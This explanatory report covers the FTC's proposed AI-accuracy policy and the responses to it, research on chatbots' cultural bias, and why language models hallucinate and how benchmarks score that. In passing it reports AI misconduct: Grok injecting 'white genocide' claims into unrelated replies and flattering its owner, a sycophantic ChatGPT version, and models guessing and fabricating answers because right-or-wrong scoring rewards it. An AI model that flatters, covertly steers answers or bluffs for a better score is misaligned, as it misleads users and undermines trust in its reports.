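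Sayyed calls the exemption sensible and wants the agency to expand it. The Cato Institute asks how the FTC would tell a hallucination from a political decision, and whether companies could escape enforcement by calling every awkward answer a mistake. The FTC could rarely tell from the chatbot's answer alone. Training instructions and internal messages might show the difference, and the FTC can demand those, so the problem is less severe than Cato suggests. But the agency would have to investigate a company's intentions in detail on the basis of a few suspicious answers.

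The distinction between limits and decisions is also less clear than the FTC needs it to be. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage models to guess when their scoring gives no credit for abstaining. A developer who keeps that scoring to get a better benchmark result has made a decision, and that decision is partly responsible for some of the model's fabrications. If undisclosed aims can make a product deceptive, favoring high scores over honest uncertainty seems to be a plausible example of such an aim, but the FTC's examples are about equity.

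Another footnote exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed finds no basis for this in deception law. A user who asks for computer code and is refused under an undisclosed safety limit does not get what they wanted, and neither does a user whose answer the developer adjusted for equity. Consumers may well expect safety refusals and not equity adjustments. That would justify treating the two differently, but the FTC would have to show that consumers have those expectations.

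### What a company would have to disclose

A company can pursue aims other than accuracy, but the FTC would require it to tell users clearly when it puts those aims ahead of what they asked for or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a notice that appears once and is then found only in the small print. The further the chatbot departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

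This makes the proposal less drastic than its title suggests, because a company could keep a fairness adjustment and describe it openly. It also weakens the FTC's claim that state anti-discrimination laws conflict with Section 5. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), a law firm guide, recommends that companies check whether their public accuracy claims match their training objectives, and keep records of how they weigh competing objectives.

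Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF consider the notice itself unconstitutional. US law generally allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures from businesses. A company required to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, however, would be making a statement about its own beliefs that it might think false. Sayyed sees the same danger if the FTC dictates the wording, but thinks a rule limited to accurate, factual disclosure would avoid it.

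The three groups suggest disclosing things that already exist, such as a model's training sources or its system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They are more cautious about requiring benchmark results because many benchmarks do not reliably measure what they are supposed to.

Publishing system prompts would reveal only part of the steering that worries the FTC. Bhatia and colleagues found that the sample answers used in post-training can also shift a model's stance. Because that shift is in the model's weights, outsiders would need to see the training examples or test the model themselves to detect it.

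### The argument that no neutral baseline exists

The phrase "suppression of accuracy" suggests that a model starts with accurate answers and its developer then suppresses them. The three groups reply that no such model exists. After pre-training, a model is accurate only in the sense that its predictions match patterns in its training text. If a mistake is common in that text, an accurate prediction of the next word may repeat it.

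A model at that stage would also be of little use as a chatbot, because it may continue a passage endlessly when the user wanted a short reply. Developers have to teach it to take turns, answer questions and adopt a manner, which requires someone to decide which answers are better. The joint comment cites Rozado and Tetlock, who argue that even a broad cross-section of raters would pass on the assumptions of their society and time.

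In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen also accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build AI systems. ACT, a trade group for app developers, objects that the "best output" depends on the product, since a creative-writing tool and an assistant for children should not give the same response.

The evidence on post-training supports this argument. None of the immigration stances that Bhatia and colleagues produced was the model's original stance, and the model learned even neutrality from examples.

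However, the argument is weaker against a narrow deception case. The three groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate. If a developer advertises accurate statistics and privately instructs its model to misreport them, an investigator can compare the advertisement with the instruction without needing a neutral baseline. Sayyed would confine the FTC to cases of this kind, where it could verify whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid.

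The same argument means that those who want fairness rules have more to justify. If every model reflects choices, finding a slant in a chatbot's answers does not show that the developer did anything wrong. A regulator has to say which slant is unacceptable and why, for example because the chatbot gives Tamil speakers worse medical information. NIST has admitted that people disagree about the baseline for calling a gap between groups a harm.

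### An official test of accuracy as a test of opinion

The three groups also make a legal argument based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display, and how, as expression. They say that a developer makes similar editorial choices when it trains a chatbot, and that users have their own right to receive the results. They also argue that an official must examine the content of an answer to judge its accuracy, so the standard regulates content.

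They compare the FTC's plan to a rule for newspapers. Newspapers say they report the truth, and readers believe them. By the FTC's reasoning, an agency could order one with an undisclosed political slant to change its editorial practices or print a permanent warning. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection.

The comparison is useful but imperfect. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but nobody at an AI company reads each answer before the user does. *Moody* concerned other people's posts and did not decide whether training a model is protected expression. Sayyed points out that Justice Barrett raised the question of AI in a separate opinion and left it open.

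The groups' account of the proposal's political direction is better supported. The FTC's examples of improper aims include equity and correcting historical injustice, and the proposal refers to Trump's order against "woke AI". The groups warn that a later commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers about climate science or vaccine safety. They also doubt that this administration can judge truth impartially, because its public health agency rejects the World Health Organization's finding that vaccines do not cause autism.

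They also expect enforcement to depend on politics. In 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and after another update it praised its owner, Elon Musk, extravagantly. The groups say the FTC never investigated Grok's maker, xAI, and contrast this with the administration's public fight with Anthropic, which Trump called a "woke company". They doubt that the FTC will challenge election deepfake laws in conservative states, although these laws too may require a company to alter what its system produces.

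The FTC cannot enforce a policy statement as if it were a law. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order that tried to enforce principles from one of the agency's own policy statements against the internet provider Comcast. The court found that the order had no sufficient basis in statute. Sayyed says the FTC would need a formal rulemaking, with hearings and a proper record, to create binding duties. The three groups doubt that even this would be enough without new powers from Congress.

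A statement without legal force can still change what companies do. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court, so a cautious developer may drop a fairness adjustment to avoid one. The groups call this kind of pressure "jawboning". The worry is realistic, especially as the FTC admits that it cannot say exactly where bias begins.

### Where Cato and R Street agree with the FTC

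The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC's complaint about state laws. It says that Colorado's law and others like it would force companies to retrain their models, add commentary or withhold answers that the First Amendment may protect. It considers these editorial decisions, like OpenAI's decision to rework a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much. By the same reasoning, xAI's stated pursuit of "objective truth" is an editorial policy.

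Cato therefore rejects the federal remedy too. The FTC's precedents concerned measurable claims, such as a promise of no hidden fees. Cato sees no comparable way to measure whether a chatbot is helpful or truth-seeking. Americans disagree about race, gender and immigration, so any answer on these subjects will disappoint a large group of users. If their disappointed expectations count as evidence of deception, no company can comply.

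Cato also worries about how far the theory could extend. It sees very similar reasoning in the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its choice of stories might deceive users. The *New York Times* promises "all the news that's fit to print", and Fox News used to call itself "Fair & Balanced". Many readers and viewers think neither lives up to its slogan.

Cato says that Anthropic's Fable 5 model might break the FTC's policy because safety filters send certain questions to a less capable model, but the FTC's exemption for cybersecurity limits could cover at least some of those filters. A more convincing example is a company that wants its chatbot to emphasise biological sex and then faces a future commission that considers gender identity the more accurate account.

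In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), Purnell and Thierer count more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws in the United States, most of them in the states. A developer cannot easily build fifty versions of one chatbot, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to write a national framework and the FTC to deal only with state laws that burden interstate commerce, but they oppose using Section 5 for "algorithmic speech-policing".

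The two think tanks, like the administration, dislike state fairness rules, but they don't want a federal accuracy test to replace them. Cato would have the FTC teach people how to evaluate chatbot answers. That would respect free speech, but it would not help much with adjustments that users cannot see. A well-educated user can check a date or a quotation but has no way to know that the same chatbot gives other people different advice.

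### Facts, law and values

Several parts of this dispute are factual. A survey could show whether people expect a chatbot to pursue accuracy above everything else, and company records could show whether developers secretly distort facts. Neither side has produced that evidence. The three groups criticise the FTC for assuming what consumers expect, but then write that xAI steered Grok "contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations". They are probably right about Grok, since few people who ask about an unrelated topic expect to hear about South Africa. But if a developer can violate consumers' expectations, the FTC's basic idea is less incoherent than the groups claim.

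Whether correcting for bias makes a system less accurate is also a factual question. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the FTC's premise, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. A coalition of civil rights organisations led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) has asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. The answer depends on the correction. Forcing a model that predicts loan repayment perfectly to approve equal shares of two groups would introduce errors, but teaching a chatbot to recognise Arabic names it now confuses would remove some.

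All sides accept that the government may punish fraud, and the free-speech groups support the FTC's case against DoNotPay. They disagree about whether a slogan such as "truth-seeking" makes a promise specific enough to break, and whether the First Amendment protects the design choices behind an answer. Courts will have to decide both questions. A broad ruling for developers could also make the People-First Chatbot Bill harder to defend. EPIC and its allies want courts to treat chatbots as products, while the three groups argue that selling an AI system as a product does not remove its protection as speech, any more than it does for a book.

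On values, the two sides disagree about whose hidden influence is more dangerous. A few companies can shape the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive, and the FTC treats their undisclosed steering as the main threat. The free-speech groups fear the government more, because a dissatisfied user can switch from Grok to Claude but cannot switch to another federal regulator. That argument is strongest when users can tell how the chatbots differ. If all the leading developers make similar adjustments and disclose none of them, competition gives users little protection.

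## Do current chatbots favour some cultures over others?

Most studies find that chatbots do not treat all cultures alike, although researchers mean several things by cultural bias. Some ask whose values a model's answers resemble. Others test whether a model knows the names and foods of a place, or count which countries it mentions when the user has not named one. The same model can favour the West on one test and Japan on another.

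The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and many of the others are small open models that few people use for everyday chat. So the results are better evidence of a pattern across models than of how any one product behaves today.

### Placing a model on a map of values

The best-known test uses a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew to compare countries. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

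A country's place on the map depends on how its people answered ten questions in the World Values Survey or its European counterpart, including how happy they are, whether they trust others, how important God is in their lives and whether abortion can be justified. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how researchers turn the answers into coordinates. They put the answers on a common scale and apply the surveys' weights, which correct for groups that a sample over- or under-represents. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between people, and a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. After some adjustment, these two sums become the country's coordinates.

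Researchers place a model on the map by asking it the same ten questions, usually after telling it to answer as "an average human being". It must reply with a number or one of the listed options. They repeat the questions with slightly different instructions, such as to answer as "a typical person", and average the results. The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

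In an example with invented coordinates, a model lands at (2.0, 0.8), on the self-expressive and slightly secular side. Northland is at (1.7, 1.2) and Southland is at (−0.4, −1.0).

- Distance from Northland: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5
- Distance from Southland: √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0

The model's answers are six times as far from Southland's as from Northland's. The distance does not show which of the ten questions caused the gap, and two models at the same point may answer several of them differently.

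*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024) used this method to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. The models differed little on self-expression and more on religion and tradition, with no trend over time.

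Tao and colleagues could not tell what caused the cultural bias, but they suggested the training text, the English prompts and the values of the American staff who built the models as possible causes. They also warned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation.

### How precise the positions are

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, a larger replication from August 2026, covers twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models refused too many questions for the researchers to place them on the map. The other ten, including four from China, were all in its self-expressive half.

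The individual positions were much less reliable. The researchers asked each question with instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, which should make no difference to anyone's values. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, almost the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao's study (2.42). Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by only 0.11.

The researchers measured this instability with a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. They added the variation in a model's answers when they repeated the question to the variation when they reworded the instructions, then divided the total by the variation between models. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.4 points on repetition and 0.8 on rewording, while models differ from one another by 1.0. The ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences the test is supposed to detect.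 The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question they could score.

This is a good reason to distrust rankings of models by culture, but a weaker reason to doubt that models lean Western. The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not between countries. If every model gives much the same Western-looking answer, the ratio can be high even though the shared lean is obvious.

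Refusals cause a different problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion could be justified, however the researchers worded the instructions. AceGPT, a model post-trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. These are among the questions that best separate cultures on the map, so refusals may leave out the answers that matter most. To get around a refusal, the researchers at one stage asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. That wording produced much noisier, less reliable answers than the original.

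Models also have answering habits that have little to do with values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large literature on these habits. In one experiment, GPT-4 picked the same answer position up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over every arrangement of the prompt removed the effect. In another, Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires, which often measure the same trait with opposite statements. A person who agrees that she is talkative will usually disagree that she is quiet, but models that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

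A tendency like this could affect the values map. Four models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, including GPT-4o, always gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10 for justifiability. This may reflect strong tolerance, but a model that tends to pick the top number would give the same answer.

### Comparing whole populations, and whether models favour home

A national average can hide most of what people in a country believe. If half of them answer 1 to a question on a ten-point scale and half answer 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half has the same average. Comparing the averages would show no gap between the model and the country, although nobody in the country answered 5 or 6.

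Researchers can avoid this by comparing whole distributions of answers. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average number of points that answers must move to turn one set into the other. In the example, the 1s would move up to 5 and the 10s down to 6, four points each. Dividing by nine, the largest possible move on a ten-point scale, gives a score of 0.44, where 0 is a perfect match.

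Czolgowski and Iyasele used this measure in a study from September 2026. They took one question from the World Values Survey, on the importance of God, and had three open models answer it 100 times for each of 63 demographic profiles. One profile was an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Among real men in that group, 37% chose 10. The Polish model Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, for a score of 0.365.

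The study also tested whether models favour the country they come from. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which was missing from that round of the survey. Lower scores are better.

| Model and developer's country | American profiles | Slovak profiles | Chinese profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

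None of the models did best on its own country, and the Chinese model, Qwen, did worst on Chinese people. Just over half of the Chinese respondents said God was not at all important, yet Qwen kept rating God's importance at 7 or 8. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the people who rated Qwen's training answers found moderate piety safer than blunt disbelief, but they did not test this.

Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that a narrow cluster of answers is easier to match than a wide spread, so the other two models' low scores for China may not show much understanding of the country. They also say Gemma answered 7 for nearly every profile, but that cannot be true of the Chinese profiles. The average human answer for those was 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would score about 0.47, whereas Gemma scored 0.199.

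Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, did find a difference by origin. Western models put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. This is compatible with Qwen's result, since a model could value harmony and still misjudge how religious Chinese people are. But on the values map, the Chinese models Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B were almost as self-expressive as GPT-4o, so a government that commissions a national model hoping for national values should check whether it has them.

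### From survey answers to advice

A model's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it tells users, who rarely ask it to fill in a questionnaire and are more likely to ask, for example, whether to accept an arranged marriage. One study that Didenko and colleagues cite found a typical correlation of only 0.04 between models' answers to a values questionnaire and the text they wrote about concrete situations. Another, however, found that multiple-choice and open answers were fairly consistent.

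*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* therefore tests advice directly by presenting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with users from ten countries and prompts in seven languages. Two other models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). From each rating, the researcher then subtracted the country's score on a related survey question, converted to the same scale. For example, India scored 2.08 on women's roles, so if advice to an Indian woman were rated 3.9, it would be 1.82 points more individualist than Indian opinion.

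On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, it was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, followed by India, at 0.82. Germany's gap was 0.68, which suggests that the models are also more individualist than at least part of the West.

The gap varied widely with the subject of the question. It was about 1.8 for arranged marriage and for a woman's career after her wedding. When users asked whether to challenge a manager, all three models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers would predict. The study suggests that the models learned this deference from human-resources guides and management forums.

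Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey score, by 0.43 points. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japanese people as group-minded. That may be right, but Japan also had the highest individualism score of the ten countries, 4.07, so if a model gave everybody the same moderately individualist advice, that advice would also fall below Japan's score.

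The size of the gaps is also uncertain because the two rating models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. More importantly, the subtraction puts survey answers and advice on the same scale. A survey records what people generally believe, but someone who asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage may already have doubts about it, and a local friend might also give her more individualist advice than the survey average.

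The user's language also mattered, but its effect varied by chatbot. For the same stated country, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. English-only tests, such as those in the map studies, could therefore miss some of what users see in other languages.

Didenko and colleagues used a method between a survey and a request for open-ended advice. They wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, and had 20 models choose between them many times. The models chose the secular option, or the one that favoured personal freedom over obedience, 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour but 57% when acting as a person's agent. DeepSeek v3.2's choices on questions of freedom and obedience hardly changed with its role, while the Russian model GigaChat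 2 Max's share shifted by 46 percentage points.

The models' ranking changed less than their scores, at least at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, and GPT-5 stayed in the bottom quarter on the freedom questions. Some models in the middle moved by up to 14 places. Testing eleven models in Russian too changed their scores by only three or four percentage points on average and left most of the ranking unchanged. Russian models did not shift more than the others.

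GYROval presented the two options in each scenario in a fixed order. Among the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify the secular or freedom-favouring option automatically, it came second in 129. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore look more liberal in every role and both languages, and GYROval's high consistency does not rule this out. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details do not survive. No people took the test, so there is no way to tell whether a score is too liberal for Russia or any other country.

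Despite these problems, the lean towards individualism and self-expression is unlikely to be a quirk of one method, because it appears both in multiple-choice surveys of models from several countries and in the free-text advice of three leading American models. Claims about a particular model's cultural position, or about small differences between companies, have much less support.

### Names, foods and places

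A model may share a user's values and still confuse her culture with another. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine Asian languages. Native speakers helped collect 19,530 names, dishes, drinks, places, authors and sports clubs, each associated with an Asian culture or with the West. The researchers also took sentences from social media and left a blank in each for one of these items. In one Korean sentence, the writer is going to Korea and absolutely has to try [blank].

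The researchers paired each Asian item with each Western one and checked which the model assigned a higher probability of filling the gap. Two Korean drinks and two Western ones make four pairs, so a model that ranks the Western drink higher in one of them scores 25%. In sentences where only an Asian item makes sense, a good model should score close to zero.

The four models, open ones from Meta, Alibaba, Cohere and Google, mostly scored between 30% and 40%. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so they favoured the right culture more often than not, but by a modest margin. More surprisingly, their scores were only slightly higher for sentences that could refer to any culture, so mentioning Korea made little difference.

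Here the developer's country did seem to matter. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers suspect that it was trained on more relevant text, but they could not check because the companies keep their training data secret. They found that models performed better in languages whose script made up a larger share of their token vocabulary.

Naous and colleagues' other results do not show a simple preference for the West. They asked the models whether a sentence was positive or negative, then swapped an Asian item for a Western one, which should not change the answer. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western items with negative feeling, while Qwen often linked Asian items with positive feeling. When the models had to find an item in a longer passage, they were usually more accurate with Asian items, although Llama and Qwen did better with Western ones in Vietnamese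 and Urdu. The gaps between cultures often reached 12 to 20 percentage points in the Asian languages, compared with 1 to 5 in English.

### The preference for Japan

The picture of Western bias is more complicated when prompts leave the choice of country to the model. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that named no place. For example, they asked what values shape family life, and told the model to answer briefly and choose the place itself. They put the questions to eight models in 24 languages and used another model to identify the countries mentioned in the answers.

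The models usually named a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers left these answers out, five of the eight models mentioned Japan more than any other country. Two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned Japan and the United States equally often. Llama 4 Maverick named Japan 2,701 times and the United States 1,074 times. Japan fell to third or fourth place for questions about politics and history, while the United States led for geography and the economy.

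The pattern was especially clear in English, where Japan came up 2,893 times in 10,560 answers (27%), while all the countries with English as an official language together accounted for 31%. In languages with little text on the web, such as Assamese and Sundanese, models mostly named the speakers' own country and mentioned few others.

The bias towards certain countries seems to develop during post-training. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared twelve base models with their finished versions, in English only. In eleven of the twelve pairs, the finished model's answers were less evenly spread between countries and often concentrated on Japan and the United States, even though most finished models mentioned more countries overall.

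For a few models, the developer had also published intermediate versions, so the researchers could see when the change happened. In one of them, OLMo-2-7B, a measure of evenness that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and was 0.64 in the finished version. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' results on political topics. However, a base model and a chatbot respond to questions differently, so part of the difference may come from the format.

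These findings do not mean that chatbots reflect Japanese values. A model that uses Japan as its stock example of an interesting culture may have little information about ordinary Japanese life, and the advice study found that models misjudged Japanese opinion. Still, chatbots favour Japan and the United States at the expense of other places. A Kenyan student who asks in English about wedding customs is more likely to read about Kyoto than about anywhere in Africa, and a test that measures only Western bias would miss this.

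### Telling a model which culture to represent

The easiest remedy is cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. When Tao and colleagues repeated their survey with this instruction, the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and local opinion fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer for 71% of countries. For GPT-4-turbo, the figure was 81%. The distance from Jordan dropped from 4.10 to 0.36.

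For other countries, the instruction made the match worse. GPT-4o had matched Finland almost exactly without it, but when the model was told to answer as a Finn, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Switzerland's rose from 0.45 to 2.48, and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94. A developer who added the user's country to every prompt would therefore improve the average match but worsen it for users from some countries, and would have to test each country to find out which.

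Answering a survey as an average Jordanian is also different from advising a real one. In the advice study, two-thirds of the prompts for users outside the United States stated the user's country, but the answers were still much more individualist than local opinion on average.

### Retraining can move the bias elsewhere

Developers can also change the model itself. After their first test, Czolgowski and Iyasele gave Bielik further training on the five profiles it had matched worst, all of them American. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The training set had 1,180 examples, each pairing a survey question with the relevant group's most common answer. It contained no questions about religion, so the model could not memorise the right answers for the test.

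The training took less than 15 minutes and reduced the mismatch for all five profiles, by 16.8% on average. Bielik had apparently learned something about how these Americans answer surveys in general. But the mismatch for Chinese profiles rose by 50.2%, with increases for 20 of the 23. The mismatch for Slovak profiles fell by 10.4%, probably because Slovaks and Americans give similar answers about God. The five profiles that Bielik matched worst were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

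Czolgowski and Iyasele argue that the training pushed the model's answers upwards for everyone. This helped with religious populations and hurt with secular ones. The average change across all profiles outside the target group was not statistically significant, so a regulator who looked only at that average would have missed the damage.

The same treatment failed with the Chinese model, Qwen. Its mismatch grew for four of the five Chinese profiles the treatment was supposed to help, and by 13.9% on average. Qwen is much smaller than Bielik and began with a larger error, and either could explain the failure. The study covers one survey question and three countries, so it cannot show how often retraining backfires, but it does show that a developer needs to check the groups it was not trying to help.

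Another problem with training on each group's most common answer is that it teaches the majority view, even though the purpose of comparing distributions was to capture disagreement. In the United States, 39% of respondents gave the importance of God the highest rating, and another cluster gave it the lowest. A chatbot that treated every American as moderately religious would match the national average of 6.7 but misjudge many people.

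Matching a chatbot's answers to a country's average can therefore create a new stereotype. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Hu and Collier, who found that facts such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. A chatbot that infers a Nigerian woman's wishes from her nationality will often be wrong. It would do better to ask what she wants, or to explain how people around her and elsewhere see the choice. None of these studies asked users in Nigeria or India which advice they found more useful. Asking them would test a remedy better than measuring how close a chatbot's answers are to a survey average.

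## How often chatbots hallucinate, and why

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from under 1% to over 70%. Much of the difference comes from how hard the questions are, whether the model can search the web, and which total the tester divides the errors by. Hallucination should still be easier to measure than cultural bias, because a birthday or a court citation is usually either right or wrong.

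### Why a base model invents facts

Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model will make errors even if its training text has none. They started with the task of judging whether a statement is valid, which is easier than writing. Half the statements in the test are valid ones from the training text, and half are random errors. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a tester can use it to sort the statements by counting those above a certain cut-off as valid.

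Writing valid statements is harder than sorting them. For any base model,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text. If V/E and δ are both close to zero, a model that sorts 15% of the statements wrongly will make errors in at least about 30% of what it writes.

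Models do well where the text follows a pattern, as spelling does, but can only guess a birthday they have never seen. Developers can't count the facts missing from the training text directly, so they use the facts that appear there once to estimate how often a model will be asked about a missing one. This works because, as Alan Turing found, the share of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose the text gives birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are for people whose birthday appears nowhere else. By Turing's estimate, the next birthday question of the same kind has a 20% chance of being about somebody new. The base model has learned that a date usually follows such a question, so it supplies one, which will be right about once in 365 times. It therefore gets roughly 20% of these questions wrong. The model may still get the birthdays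 it saw once right, since they serve only to estimate how often it will be asked about ones it never saw.

The exact result includes some corrections. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N the number of examples, and E now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples and about 8% with a million.

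This minimum applies to base models because pre-training keeps δ small. If a model assigned too much probability to the statements above the cut-off, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the excess. Post-training can make δ larger. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. A finished chatbot can therefore fall below the minimum if it learns to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be too limited for most users.

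Other errors have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the letters and counted correctly. Better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

The theory also explains little about false claims already in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework counts any statement in the training documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' newer proof can define errors as falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains none. They expect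 real text, with its mistakes and half-truths, to produce higher error rates.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring discourages this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide suggested that an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

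They propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model the rule in advance. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Suppose a model is 60% confident of an answer. Under ordinary scoring, a guess earns 0.6 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing pays. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The guess now earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

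| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some school examinations already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions because developers facing a hidden penalty have to guess how cautious the model should be. If the threshold is known, one model can be the best at every level of caution. They also want the penalties in mainstream benchmarks, since a developer can accept a poor result on a specialist hallucination test if guessing still raises its model's scores on the well-known leaderboards.

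Two small OpenAI models rank differently depending on whether wrong answers are penalized. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* reports their results on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, without web access. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is two points ahead. If one point is subtracted for each percent answered wrongly, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

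This fits the theory but weakens the case for blaming benchmarks. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company evidently made a small model much more cautious while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Their proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring. It does not measure how much chatbots hallucinate because developers pursue those scores. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

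### Three denominators for one error count

A tester can divide the number of wrong answers a model gives by all the questions, by the questions the model tried to answer, or by the questions it did not answer correctly. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA without web access. The percentages of right and wrong answers come from Wizwand, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

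| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% |
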